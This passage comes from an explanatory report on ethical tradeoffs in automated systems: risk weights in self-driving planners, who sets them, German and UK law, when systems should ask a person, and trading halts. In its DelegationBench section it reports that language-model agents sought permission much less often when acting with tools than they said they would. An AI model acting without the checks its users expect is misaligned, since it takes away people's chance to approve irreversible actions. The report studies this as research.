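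| Worst-off, J_M | The largest H, raised to a power γ of at least 1 | Favours milder worst injuries, however unlikely |
| Responsibility, J_R | Sum of r × R, where r is at least 0 and below 1 | Gives less weight to people who caused the danger |

The responsibility score r depends on three things. A road user who would have to break a traffic rule for the collision to happen gets a higher score. So does one who had more room to avoid it, such as the driver behind in a rear-end crash. Drivers of motor vehicles always get a small score because their vehicles bring more danger to the road. r stays below 1 so that the planner always gives some weight to everyone's risk. The formula as posted doesn't fully guarantee this, because J_B is an average and J_R is a sum. With two road users, these two terms would count extra risk to the responsible person as a gain if r were above one half. Dividing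 J_R by the number of road users would fix this, so it may just be a slip in the notation.

In this example, the car must pass between the cyclist and the oncoming van. All the numbers are invented, and the van's driver is left out to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Path close to the cyclist | Path close to the van |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 2% × 0.6 = 0.012 | 0.5% × 0.6 = 0.003 |
| Passenger's risk | 0.5% × 0.4 = 0.002 | 1.5% × 0.8 = 0.012 |
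| Average risk | 0.007 | 0.0075 |
| Difference in risk | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Worst harm | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The path close to the cyclist scores better on overall risk and worst harm, and the path close to the van scores better on equality. With equal weights and γ at 1, the car takes the path close to the cyclist, mainly because the paths differ by 0.2 on worst harm and by at most 0.001 on the other two measures. A higher γ raises harm to a higher power, which shrinks it, and with γ at 40 the same equal weights send the car towards the van. So a committee that set only the three weights would leave an important moral choice to whoever set γ.

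Equal weights can also have the odd effect of making the planner favour a path that raises one person's risk and lowers nobody's. Suppose a third path has the same worst harm as the first and leaves the cyclist's risk at 0.012, but raises the passenger's from 0.002 to 0.008. The average risk rises by 0.003, but the difference between the two people falls by 0.006, so the planner ranks the third path above the first. Philosophers call this levelling down. In this formula it can happen whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on overall risk.

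### Tests of the planner

Geisslinger and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and highways in several parts of the world. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were built to be dangerous. They compared their planner, with equal weights, against a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users didn't react to the car.

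Most of the risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest for each group of road users. Other people's risk was significantly lower under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's own risk was similar. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the most risk because a collision hurts them more.

In the simulated crashes, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same harm under both planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The simulations are therefore better evidence that the planner moves estimated risk away from vulnerable people than that it reduces their injuries. The Technical University of Munich said in February 2023 that the software had run only in simulation and that road tests with a research car would follow (TUM, 2023).

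The planner also estimates everybody's risk from the car's point of view. Tolksdorf and colleagues object that people around the car may not know what it is about to do, even when its planner has the exact path. When the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, the planner may rate the manoeuvre as safe while the other driver finds it alarming. Their own planner therefore estimates how well other road users can predict the car. In one merging scene, it took a narrow gap when other road users could predict the car well, and waited for a wider gap when they could not. The researchers also tried a purely altruistic version that ignored the car's own risk. It produced the highest total risk of the three versions they tested because it put so much risk on the car.

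### Rival designs

Engineers who distrust weights can rank people or principles instead. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes an earlier planner that ranks road users by priority and reduces their collision risk in that order. In the example above, a car that ranked the cyclist first would take the path close to the van and multiply the passenger's risk by six.

In their 2021 article, Geisslinger and colleagues accept that strict rules are easy to program and explain. But they object that such rules ignore how likely each outcome is, so a car may do something dangerous to obey one. They also object that engineers would need a rule for every unusual case. These objections are strong against a long list of rules but weaker against a short one. Their own planner also follows a strict rule, since it ranks any path within the risk limit above any path that exceeds it.

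Li and Okhrin's software, EthicAR, uses reinforcement learning to maximise a reward for smooth, safe progress while keeping a separate score for ethical risk below a limit. The score combines overall risk, equality and worst harm in the same way as the Munich planner. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the training method replays them more often. Li and Okhrin trained EthicAR on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 new ones.

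| Version, at the strictest cost limit | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical cost | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Selfish cost | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, no risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |

The ethical version was also safer for the car's occupants than the selfish one. Li and Okhrin conclude that considerate driving protects everyone, but the selfish version kept the car's risk lower at the loosest of their three limits. The results also varied widely between scenes, and the figure of 0.071 has a standard deviation of 0.074. In one scene, the car was behind a cyclist, and traffic was queued in the opposite lane. The ordinary version tried to squeeze past, while EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist.

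In the Munich planner, people can change a weight and see the effect on the next path. EthicAR's weights affect only its training, so changing them means training it again. Its limit also applies to the average cost, so it has the weakness that Singh and colleagues found in agents trained this way. Some of its moral choices are also in the ordinary reward, where its designers chose to subtract 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, subtract 10 for hitting a vehicle, and add 25 for arriving.

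Another approach leaves the planner unchanged and adds software that checks the car's behaviour. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes this as supervision, though no person watches the car. The software scores the behaviour from 0 to 1 on behalf of three people. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, a cyclist wants it to keep its distance and not stay close behind for long, and a driver wants to make progress. If any score falls below 0.7, the planner must look for another path.

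In a simulation of a narrow road with a slow cyclist, the car without the checker stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the checker, the car followed for about 11 seconds, until the driver's score dropped below 0.7. It then crossed into the oncoming lane, overtook, and arrived after 18 seconds. The driver's score starts falling only after ten seconds of close following, so less than two seconds of simulated impatience made the car break a lane rule.

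Some experts would probably accept an automated car breaking a traffic rule for the sake of safety. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists about overtaking a cyclist across a double yellow line. The specialists consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the traffic rule. But the checker only detects that someone has a complaint, without determining whose complaint should take priority.

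*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) scored four possible paths for an automated car behind a cyclist. The car could pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights for the policymaker, driver and cyclist, the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest, which is awkward for a method meant to respect the cyclist's reasons. A wider pass probably lowers the policymaker's score by more than it raises the cyclist's, because it takes the car further into the wrong lane. Small changes in the weights also switched the choice from one path to another.

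The method includes a balance factor meant to prevent anyone from being ignored, but for any given set of weights it multiplies every path's score by the same number, so it can't change which path ranks first. It may discourage designers from choosing lopsided weights, but if they choose them anyway, it doesn't protect the cyclist. Suryana and colleagues leave open what the right weights are.

### Who should set the weights

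In 2017, Contissa and colleagues proposed letting passengers choose how their car weighs their own safety against other people's, using an "ethical knob" that runs from altruist to egoist. The argument for it is self-determination, since a single setting for everyone would override some passengers' wishes. Gogoll and Müller, who oppose the idea, illustrate its appeal with an old couple who feel they have lived full lives and would sacrifice themselves, and a father who would never let his car sacrifice him.

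Gogoll and Müller reply with an argument from game theory. In a simple version, again with invented numbers, the selfish setting lowers a passenger's own risk by one unit and raises other people's by three units in total. Every passenger does better by choosing it, whatever the others do. But if they all choose it, each is on average two units worse off than if nobody had. Gogoll and Müller conclude that one mandatory setting would be best for society as a whole.

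Contissa and colleagues suggest charging passengers who choose selfish settings a higher insurance premium. This would discourage some of them, but the cyclist, who has no control over the setting, would still bear the extra risk from those who paid. The best reply to Gogoll and Müller is that people may refuse to ride in a car that doesn't put them first. If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, a fair setting that deters people from using them could lead to more deaths than a somewhat selfish one. That is a good reason to consider passengers' wishes when choosing the setting, but a weaker reason to let each passenger choose alone.

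Somebody still has to write a mandatory setting. As the 2021 article describes Gogoll and Müller's proposal, manufacturers would impose it as a common industry standard. Car makers know what their software can do and can test a setting on millions of simulated journeys before using it. But they sell to passengers, and Geisslinger warns that this gives them a reason to protect passengers first. Crashes between automated cars and trucks might then decline faster than crashes that injure cyclists. The makers could answer that regulators can judge them by results without choosing their weights. That is fair as long as regulators look at who gets hurt as well as how many.

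A planner published by academics can have a similar problem. *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the work of Geisslinger and colleagues. According to Suryana and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo said it wasn't clear how such planners select ethical principles, resolve conflicts between them, or match the law and public expectations. Hölzer (2025) reports in *Enter Technico* that Paulo and Kirchmair have since written a book arguing that the public has to decide whom cars should save.

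Geisslinger tried to measure what the public wants through an online survey of nine questions, each with two options that put different risks on two people. In one example, option A gives one person an 80 percent chance of a harm of 0.6, on a scale where 1.0 is the worst possible injury, and leaves the other safe. Option B gives the first person a 70 percent chance of a 0.4 harm and the other a 20 percent chance of a 1.0 harm. The total risk is 0.48 in both, so participants who choose A care more about avoiding the worst harm, while those who choose B care more about equality. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and all nine leave a small range.

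The 247 usable responses gave average weights of 53.5 percent for overall risk, 34.7 percent for the worst harm and 11.7 percent for equality. These weights would avoid the levelling down described above, because equality gets less than half the weight of overall risk. For about 81 percent of participants, some combination of the three principles matched all nine answers, compared with about 7 percent for random answers. So the principles seem to capture much of how these people think.

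The survey is a weak mandate. Most participants were men, the largest group was in its twenties, and Germans were heavily overrepresented. Participants also disagreed widely. The weights they gave the worst harm spanned about 85 percentage points, so the average may describe hardly anyone. A larger and more representative survey would fix the sample but not settle the disagreement, so someone with public authority has to listen to the different views and then decide. This seems better than leaving the decision to passengers or manufacturers, because both have a stake in the answer and cyclists have little say in what either chooses. Manufacturers would still supply the options and test them.

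### What the law already fixes

German public bodies have gone furthest in restricting what a car's software may take into account. In 2017 Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 guidelines. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them as putting human life before property and barring crash software from considering people's personal attributes. The commission also rejected offsetting victims against one another, though it accepted programming that reduces the number of injuries in general.

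Germany added such rules to its Road Traffic Act in 2021. A driverless vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers someone, the system may not weigh people's lives by personal characteristics. Geisslinger and colleagues' harm score is consistent with this because it uses mass, speed and angle of impact, and leaves out age and gender.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025. At that time, it planned to have the whole act in force in the second half of 2027.

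The United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules says an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk" (quoted by Geisslinger and colleagues), but it doesn't define in that phrase how much risk is tolerable. UN guidelines also compare automated cars with models of a competent and careful driver, for example when another vehicle cuts in or the one ahead brakes. Suryana and colleagues observe that these cases are ethically straightforward because everyone gains if the car avoids the collision. The comparison doesn't resolve the harder question of how much room to leave a cyclist when leaving more is worse for the passenger.

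These rules forbid some of the worst choices but leave open the main one, which is how to weigh one person's risk against another's. A planner that counted a passenger's risk ten times as heavily as a cyclist's would not obviously break the German ban on personal characteristics, because sitting in a car isn't a characteristic like age or sex. A fleet could also be safer overall than human drivers while cyclists suffered a larger share of the remaining injuries.

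### What companies disclose

The code for the Munich planner, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, is public, so anyone can inspect its weights. It has separate settings for the ethical, selfish and standard versions. Waymo publishes crash rates, including rates for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, but no large commercial operator appears to have published how its software weighs a cyclist's risk against a passenger's. Some may have no such number to publish, because a driving policy that a network has learned from data need not contain one.

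Suryana and colleagues suggest that their scoring method could help regulators infer which weights would explain a car's chosen path, without seeing the company's source code. One path wouldn't be enough, because many different weights lead to the same path. Regulators would need a series of test scenes in which different weights lead to different paths, much like the nine questions in Geisslinger's survey.

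## When a system should stop and ask a person

No committee can foresee every situation in which its weights and risk limits will be applied. A system can refer some of the remaining cases to a person, but somebody has to decide beforehand which ones. The *escalation threshold* is the condition under which the system asks a person instead of deciding by itself. The system will interrupt people over trivial matters if the threshold is too easy to meet, and settle serious questions alone if it is too hard.

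### What should trigger a question

A system might stop and ask a person when it is uncertain about the facts, as when a Waymo car asks a remote agent to confirm that a traffic light is dark. Other possible reasons to ask are a conflict between values, the risk of serious harm, and the risk of harm that no one could undo. Each can occur without the others. Suppose disconnecting a hospital server is certain to stop an intruder and also delay ten operations. The hospital's security software then faces a hard moral choice even though the facts are clear. A car may be unable to tell whether a bag ahead is paper or plastic, but the answer makes no difference to anyone.

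A confidence score estimates how likely a system's answer is to be correct. Software can often compute it with little processing, but it is a poor trigger for asking a person about a moral conflict, because better information may leave the conflict unchanged. Better sensors would help a car locate the cyclist and the van more precisely, but would not help it decide how much the cyclist's safety should count against the passenger's.

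A single overall score can also hide a conflict. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, a thesis chapter on machine ethics, compares an action that scores 0.5 on each of two moral values with one that scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Both average 0.5. A system that uses only the average might pick between them at random without anyone learning that there was a choice to make.

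A system's confidence is an unreliable guide even to its ordinary mistakes. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict mistakes better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task.

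In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) tested small, fast decision models on the video game Doom. Overall, one model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Within a single kind of decision, the score fell to 0.52. The model was right about fights 98 percent of the time and never right about when to head for the exit, and its confidence mostly reflected that difference. Designers could use such confidence ratings to find the kinds of situation a model handles badly, but not to choose which particular answers to check.

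### Whether an answer is worth waiting for

A good trigger picks out cases in which a person's judgement would help. Whether the system should actually ask also depends on how likely the answer is to arrive in time, and on what happens if it doesn't. A simple rule is to ask if

p·H + (1 − p)·F − c > A

Here p is the chance that an answer arrives before the deadline, H is the value of the person's choice, and F is the value of the fallback action, such as pulling over or halting trading. The term c is the loss from asking, and A is the value of acting at once on the policy people chose beforehand. The left side is the average result of asking.

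Suppose H = 10, A = 7, F = 4 and c = 0.5. Asking is then worth 3.5 + 6p, which is more than 7 only if p is above about 0.58. If response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 seconds, the chance of an answer within D seconds is 1 − e^(−D/20), so asking is better only if the deadline is at least about 17.5 seconds away. With a one-second deadline, p is about 0.05, and asking is worth about 3.8, compared with 7 for acting on the policy. Even 3.8 is too high, because the exponential distribution has 5 percent of answers arriving within a second, and hardly anyone could read and understand an unfamiliar question that quickly.

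The result is sensitive to the other numbers. Each row below changes one thing in the example.

| Change | Chance of an answer needed | Deadline needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 17.5 seconds |
| Mean response time of 5 seconds | 58% | 4.4 seconds |
| Fallback as good as the policy (F = 7) | 17% | 3.6 seconds |
| Worse fallback (F = 0) | 75% | 27.7 seconds |
| Less reliable person (H = 8) | 88% | 41.6 seconds |

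A better fallback helps even more than a much faster reply. If the system can carry on with its chosen policy while it waits, as a car might on an empty road, F equals A and the system risks only the burden of asking. But with a one-second deadline, asking is still worth only about 6.6.

If F is higher than A, the system has a third option, which is to take the fallback without asking anyone. Asking is better than this only if p(H − F) is greater than c. Without this extra condition, the system could ask even when no answer can arrive.

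The difference between H and A is how much a person's choice improves on the policy. It is close to zero if people would nearly always agree with the policy, or if they trust the system so much that they approve whatever it suggests. Designers could estimate it by showing people recorded situations and noting how often, and how seriously, they disagree with what the system did. But the rule requires H, F and A to be on a single scale, and a system has no such scale for a conflict nobody has ranked. The conclusion about very short deadlines is more robust than the exact numbers. In the original example, H would have to be about 76 before a one-second consultation was worthwhile.

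Researchers have studied versions of this problem for decades. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, credit Horvitz (1999) with arguing that software should use decision theory to judge when to act and when to involve its user. Scerri and colleagues (2002) then modelled transfers of control to people whose response times are uncertain.

Time also passes while a system consults another machine. In Bailo's experiment, a fast model could hand control to a slower reasoning model, but the game continued in real time while the slower model reasoned. On recorded questions with no time limit, handing over the fast model's least confident decisions raised accuracy by 13 percentage points more than handing over the same share at random (8 points when the answer options were in random order). Bailo used a separate set of games to choose the fast model and the share of decisions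 to hand over. In 33 live games, no version of the system reached the exit. Delay was one reason, but the slower model also mistook ordinary doors for locked ones.

### Options that expire one at a time

The rule treats the deadline as a single number, but options can expire at different times, as they do for the car overtaking a cyclist. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions in which information improves while options disappear. It compares the information gain with the delay cost for the options that will still be open at the next stage. The information gain is how much better the choice among them would be after the next update. The delay cost is an upper limit on what the system loses by putting off any one of them. If the gain is at least as large as the cost, the system only has to decide now whether to take one of the options about to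 expire or let them go.

Liu and colleagues ran one of their tests on a stock-ordering problem. A cheap supplier takes orders only on Monday, before a new demand forecast, while a more expensive supplier also takes them on Thursday. Software limited to the cheap supplier on Monday learned a better policy than software that could order from either that day, apparently because it had fewer pointless options to explore. The researchers then added a surcharge for late orders. When it exceeded about 0.54 per unit, placing the expensive order early was sometimes better.

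For the car, this suggests first deciding whether to drop back, since that option expires soonest. If a person is to have a say in that decision, their answer must arrive before the gap behind the cyclist closes, even though the car could still swerve later. The comparison with stock ordering is loose, however, because a person's answer, unlike a forecast, may not arrive on schedule, and because none of the tests, which also covered cash management and mazes, involved a moral choice.

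### Storing answers for the next time

A system that scores each moral value separately can check directly for conflicts between them. *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, 2023) describes such a system for a simulated electricity network. Each software agent manages one building's energy, and its actions affect four moral values: well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability. The method has five steps.

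1. Before deployment, five versions of the agent practise in the simulator. One weighs the four values equally, and each of the others concentrates on a different value. Between them they find a varied set of actions and learn how well each action serves every value over time.
2. The system divides each of these scores by the score a perfect action would have earned. This gives a satisfaction level from 0 to 100 percent, which is easier to interpret than the raw score.
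3. The user sets a minimum level for each value. Users can also accept alternatives, such as 60 percent on both ecology and well-being, or 80 percent on ecology with only 50 percent on well-being.
4. If at least one action reaches the minimum on every value, the system chooses an acceptable action without asking. If none does, the situation counts as a dilemma.
5. In a dilemma, the system looks for a stored answer that covers the situation. If it finds none, it shows the user the available actions. The user picks one and marks out a *context*, the range of situations in which the system should do the same thing again.

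Suppose the user requires at least 60 percent on both comfort and the environment. The first available action scores 90 percent on comfort and 30 on the environment, the second 50 and 50, and the third 30 and 80. None is acceptable, so the system asks. If the user had required only 50 percent on each, the system would have taken the second action without asking.

The minimum levels solve a problem that the thesis chapter describes. The original plan was to call a situation a dilemma whenever no single action was at least as good as all the others on every value. In early experiments, every situation met this definition. For example, a choice between an action that scores 0.9 on all four values and one that scores 0.900001 on the first and 0 on the rest counts as a dilemma, because the second action is slightly better on the first value. Nearly every choice involves some tradeoff, so a system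 using this definition would ask a person about nearly every choice. The minimum levels let users say which tradeoffs they are content to leave to the software.

Users also define the contexts themselves, by setting a lower and an upper limit for each of the eleven measurements the agent receives, such as the hour and the energy available. The chapter reports an attempt to group situations automatically, which still left 1,826 separate groups in 10,000 steps. A person can see that 2:00 and 2:01 in the morning call for the same answer, but that a small drop in comfort may call for a different one.

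A co-author played the user in a test of 10,000 steps. The system asked 42 questions, most of them in the first 50 steps. To keep each question manageable, it removed dominated actions and near-duplicates, which cut 45 candidate actions to an average of four. Every step was a dilemma, probably because the minimum levels were higher than the agent could reach. The system therefore used stored answers to settle the other 9,958.

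This is a small number of questions for what the chapter calls a sort of worst case. But the test only counted how often the system had to ask. It did not check whether the user would have made the same choice each time the system reused an answer. One early context covered about 800 steps. Drawing contexts that broadly is an easy way to reduce questions, but it may also apply an answer where it doesn't belong. The user had also helped design the system, and an ordinary resident might find eleven pairs of limits hard to set. Chaput and colleagues call for studies with several non-expert users.

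If the minimum levels are too high, the system treats almost every decision as a dilemma and burdens the user with questions. If they are too low, it settles some real dilemmas alone by taking the acceptable action with the best total score, which may not be the one the user wants. According to the chapter, high levels are safer because unnecessary questions don't lead to unwanted actions. That is reasonable for a heating system but less convincing when time is short, because every unanswered question leads to the fallback action, and too many questions delay all the answers. Waymo's cars asked about dark traffic lights in San Francisco as a precaution, and some of them ended up blocking the road.

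To set realistic levels, people need to know what the system can achieve. In the experiments, for instance, environmental sustainability was much harder to satisfy than the other values. The chapter warns that this knowledge could also lead people to lower their standards to match what the system can do.

The system as tested waits for the user, which would be a problem if a dilemma came up while the user was asleep. The chapter suggests that it could take a default action, record the dilemma and ask later. A car could do the same only if the default were safe enough. For cars, it might be better to run them in simulation first and have a committee answer the questions that come up. The stored answers would then be a policy chosen in advance, built from particular cases instead of weights. They would need regular review, since the agent stops learning new actions once it is deployed and people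 may change their minds.

### Acting first and apologising afterwards

A system can also act on its best guess and let people correct it. The agent mentioned earlier, which apologises and switches policy when its user seems displeased, comes from Harland and colleagues (2023). Vamplew and colleagues point out that it can switch without retraining. The system never asks, so it doesn't have to wait for an answer, and the user has no deadline for reacting.

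Correcting a system after it makes a mistake works well if the first mistake does little harm and the situation will recur. A resident who finds the bedroom too cold can complain, and the next night will be warmer. A correction may protect the next cyclist, but it cannot help one whom the car has already killed or permanently injured. It also cannot restore the only copy of a deleted file, or make people forget a medical record that the system has sent to the wrong address.

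Some harms never produce the displeasure the agent monitors for. A passenger may be quite happy with a close pass that frightened someone who is now 50 metres behind. Pollution may take years to make anyone ill. An agent that learns only from its user's reactions would count both as successes.

Irreversibility is a better reason than uncertainty for a system to ask a person before acting. If a person can easily undo an action, the system can often act first and let a person correct it afterward. If not, the system should ask when there is time and otherwise follow limits that people set in advance. Defenders of computer networks similarly sort their automated responses by how easy they are to reverse.

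### Do AI agents ask when they should?

Language models that send emails, edit files and make purchases constantly have to decide whether to check with their users. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models from five families on 156 short scenarios. Each scenario gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

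The benchmark separates asking for permission from asking for information because an agent may know every relevant fact and still need approval. Suppose a user tells an agent to clean up the generated files in a folder. The agent could move a thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. It knows the same facts about the file either way, but it has more reason to ask before deleting it permanently.

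Pochampally wrote 48 pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in only one respect. Making the action irreversible lowered the share of trials in which a model acted by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. The figures for stakes and reversibility are rough, because 13 of those 24 pairs also changed something else.

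The models were much less cautious when they had to do the work themselves. In 48 of the scenarios, Pochampally compared how a model judged a proposed action with what it did when given the same task and a set of simulated tools. All ten models asked less often when acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5 percent of its judgements but asked the user a question in only 4.2 percent of the tasks. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways. For example, the tasks never mentioned permission, and the model had to work out the action itself. Still, a developer who only asks a model when it would seek permission could badly overestimate how often it will.

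Three of the models also took tests in which a written rule determined whether to act or ask. They followed the rule with 97.3 to 100 percent accuracy, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. This is good evidence for writing down the escalation threshold instead of leaving it to the model's discretion, at least when the rule is as clear as these were. A committee can also debate a written rule such as "ask before permanently deleting anything."

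The wording of a system's question affects how useful the answer is. When a model had asked a simple permission question, a plain "yes" led it to carry out the action 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for questions about timing. A system with little time should therefore ask something that a person can settle in one word.

The scenarios were synthetic, and newer models may behave differently. The human standard was also unreliable, since the three computer science students who labelled the scenarios were unanimous on only 79 of the 156. If people disagree this much about deleting files and moving meetings, no threshold for moral conflicts will satisfy everyone.

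### Busy people and tired people

A person who supervises many systems can't answer all of them at once, so each question delays the others. Wang and colleagues model agents that lack a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time their manager would accept. An agent can search old records, ask the manager, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. The manager is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

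For an agent with no other work left, Wang and colleagues prove that the best strategy has two thresholds. One is the number of failed searches after which the agent should ask. The other is the number after which it should stop searching while it waits for the reply. Each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer at all. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

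q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

In this formula, p is the chance that the answer is in the records, and α is the chance that one search finds it if it is there. Suppose p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, so the first search succeeds 30 percent of the time. Each search carries a penalty of 0.1, and each period of delay carries a penalty of 1. An answer takes up 1 unit of the manager's time, and the manager is available in half of the periods. If the penalty for interrupting the manager is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately. It should search once before asking if that penalty is 3, three times if it is 8, and six times if it is 60. Once it has asked, it should keep searching while the manager is unavailable, until five searches in total have failed.

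An agent with other useful work can have more reason to ask early, because the manager can answer while the agent works, whereas searching for the answer takes time away from that work. In one example, the chance that the manager would have to answer rose from 50 to 75 percent when one unit of other work was added. The same reasoning favours asking early if a car can keep driving safely while it waits. The car can also withdraw the question if it finds the answer first, as Waymo's cars usually resolve their own questions before a human agent replies.

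Wang and colleagues also prove that no method of scoring each question on its own always puts the right one first. In their example, task A is urgent, but its agent will probably find the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent probably won't find the answer. If only these two are waiting, the manager should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the manager can resolve, the manager should start with B, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the manager free for the third task. A queue that always put the gravest question first could therefore do worse than one that considered all the questions together. Their method, which estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, cut costs by 18 to 31 percent on average compared with three standard rules in 864 simulated cases.

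The model assumes that the manager's answers are always correct and that some of them are already on file. These assumptions suit missing facts better than moral conflicts, though an agent could search stored moral decisions like those in Chaput's system. The model also penalizes delay at a constant rate, and no option ever disappears.

In a related field, *learning to defer*, researchers train software to decide whether to answer each case or pass it to a human expert. The training penalises the software's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the cases it passes on, so the software learns to keep the cases where it is more likely than the expert to be right.

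In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) point out that most of these methods assume the expert performs equally well all day. They cite a study of breast X-rays in which radiologists' recall, the share of real cases they caught, fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 consecutive readings. Their own system counts how many cases it has sent to the expert and becomes more selective as the expert tires. On a standard set of images, its average accuracy across different splits of the work was 76.2 percent when experts tired at a normal rate, compared with 71.6 percent for the best existing method. When experts tired rapidly, the figures were 71.7 and 67.5 percent. The tests used simulated experts and assumed that every case tired them equally, an assumption unlikely to hold for hard moral questions. In the asking rule, fatigue lowers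 H. As the table showed, lowering H from 10 to 8 raises the deadline needed from 17.5 seconds to about 42.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for systems whose experts have a backlog. The system should pass on a question only if the expected loss from a wrong machine answer exceeds the total loss from deferring, including the delay to later questions. Suppose a wrong answer causes a loss of 10 and the machine is right 80 percent of the time, so its expected loss is 2. The system should consult the expert if deferring causes a loss of 1.5, but not if a long queue has raised that loss to 3.

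Saketos and colleagues also point out that the system learns whether the machine was right only when it consults the expert. If it becomes too confident about some kind of question early on, it stops asking and never discovers the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by treating the machine as less reliable than it looks until it has enough expert answers. A system that settles moral conflicts alone has the same problem, since it gets no sign that people would have chosen differently. Having people review a sample of its decisions afterwards would help, and this can work even for decisions made in a millisecond.

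All of these methods measure the machine against a correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether a scan shows a tumour, but two careful people may disagree about how much extra risk a passenger should bear to protect a cyclist without either being mistaken. Software trained on one person's choices would learn when it is likely to disagree with that person. For moral questions, whom the system asks can therefore matter as much as the threshold for asking.

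## Automatic halts and loss-sharing rules in financial trading

In a market crash, trading programs can buy and sell thousands of times before a person can decide what the programs should do. Exchanges and regulators therefore rely on rules that reject certain orders or pause trading to give people time to respond. Crypto exchanges also have rules for choosing which traders' profitable positions to close if other traders can't pay their losses.

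Trading losses raise moral questions when a rule or a program moves them onto someone else. Most raise none, because they fall on whoever chose the risk, as when a fund bets on the oil price and loses. A broker may have to choose between carrying out a client's order and protecting everyone else from its effect on prices. After a crash, an exchange may have to decide whether completed trades stand, and each cancellation takes from one side what it gives back to the other. If a trader loses more than they deposited, somebody has to bear the rest.

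### Four controls

| Control | Who sets it | What it does | Does it settle a tradeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | The broker, before trading | Rejects an order | Yes, against the client |
| Price band | The exchanges, with regulators' approval | Blocks trades far from recent prices, then pauses the share | Partly; the pause buys time |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The exchanges, with regulators' approval | Stops trading in all shares | The short halts only buy time |
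| Kill switch | The trading firm | Cancels the firm's open orders | It stops new harm and leaves the rest to people |

Software applies a *pre-trade limit* before an order reaches the exchange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) against the broker Knight Capital, the rule requires brokers to set credit and capital limits in advance and to block orders that exceed them or look like mistakes. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. The EU's MiFID II rules, which took effect in 2018, require similar limits from firms that trade by algorithm. A client may have a good reason to sell a very large holding at once, but the software still rejects the order if it exceeds the limit.

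A *price band* limits the price of one share at a time. In the United States, the band follows the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The band prevents a careless seller from accepting a penny for a $40 share, but someone desperate enough to take any price can't sell below the band either.

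A *market-wide circuit breaker* halts all trading in a market. US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent, though neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. At 20 percent they close for the day. South Korea's thresholds are 8, 15 and 20 percent, and Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that the first two halts last 20 minutes, followed by a ten-minute auction. The Korean exchange triggered halts on 28 and 29 July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

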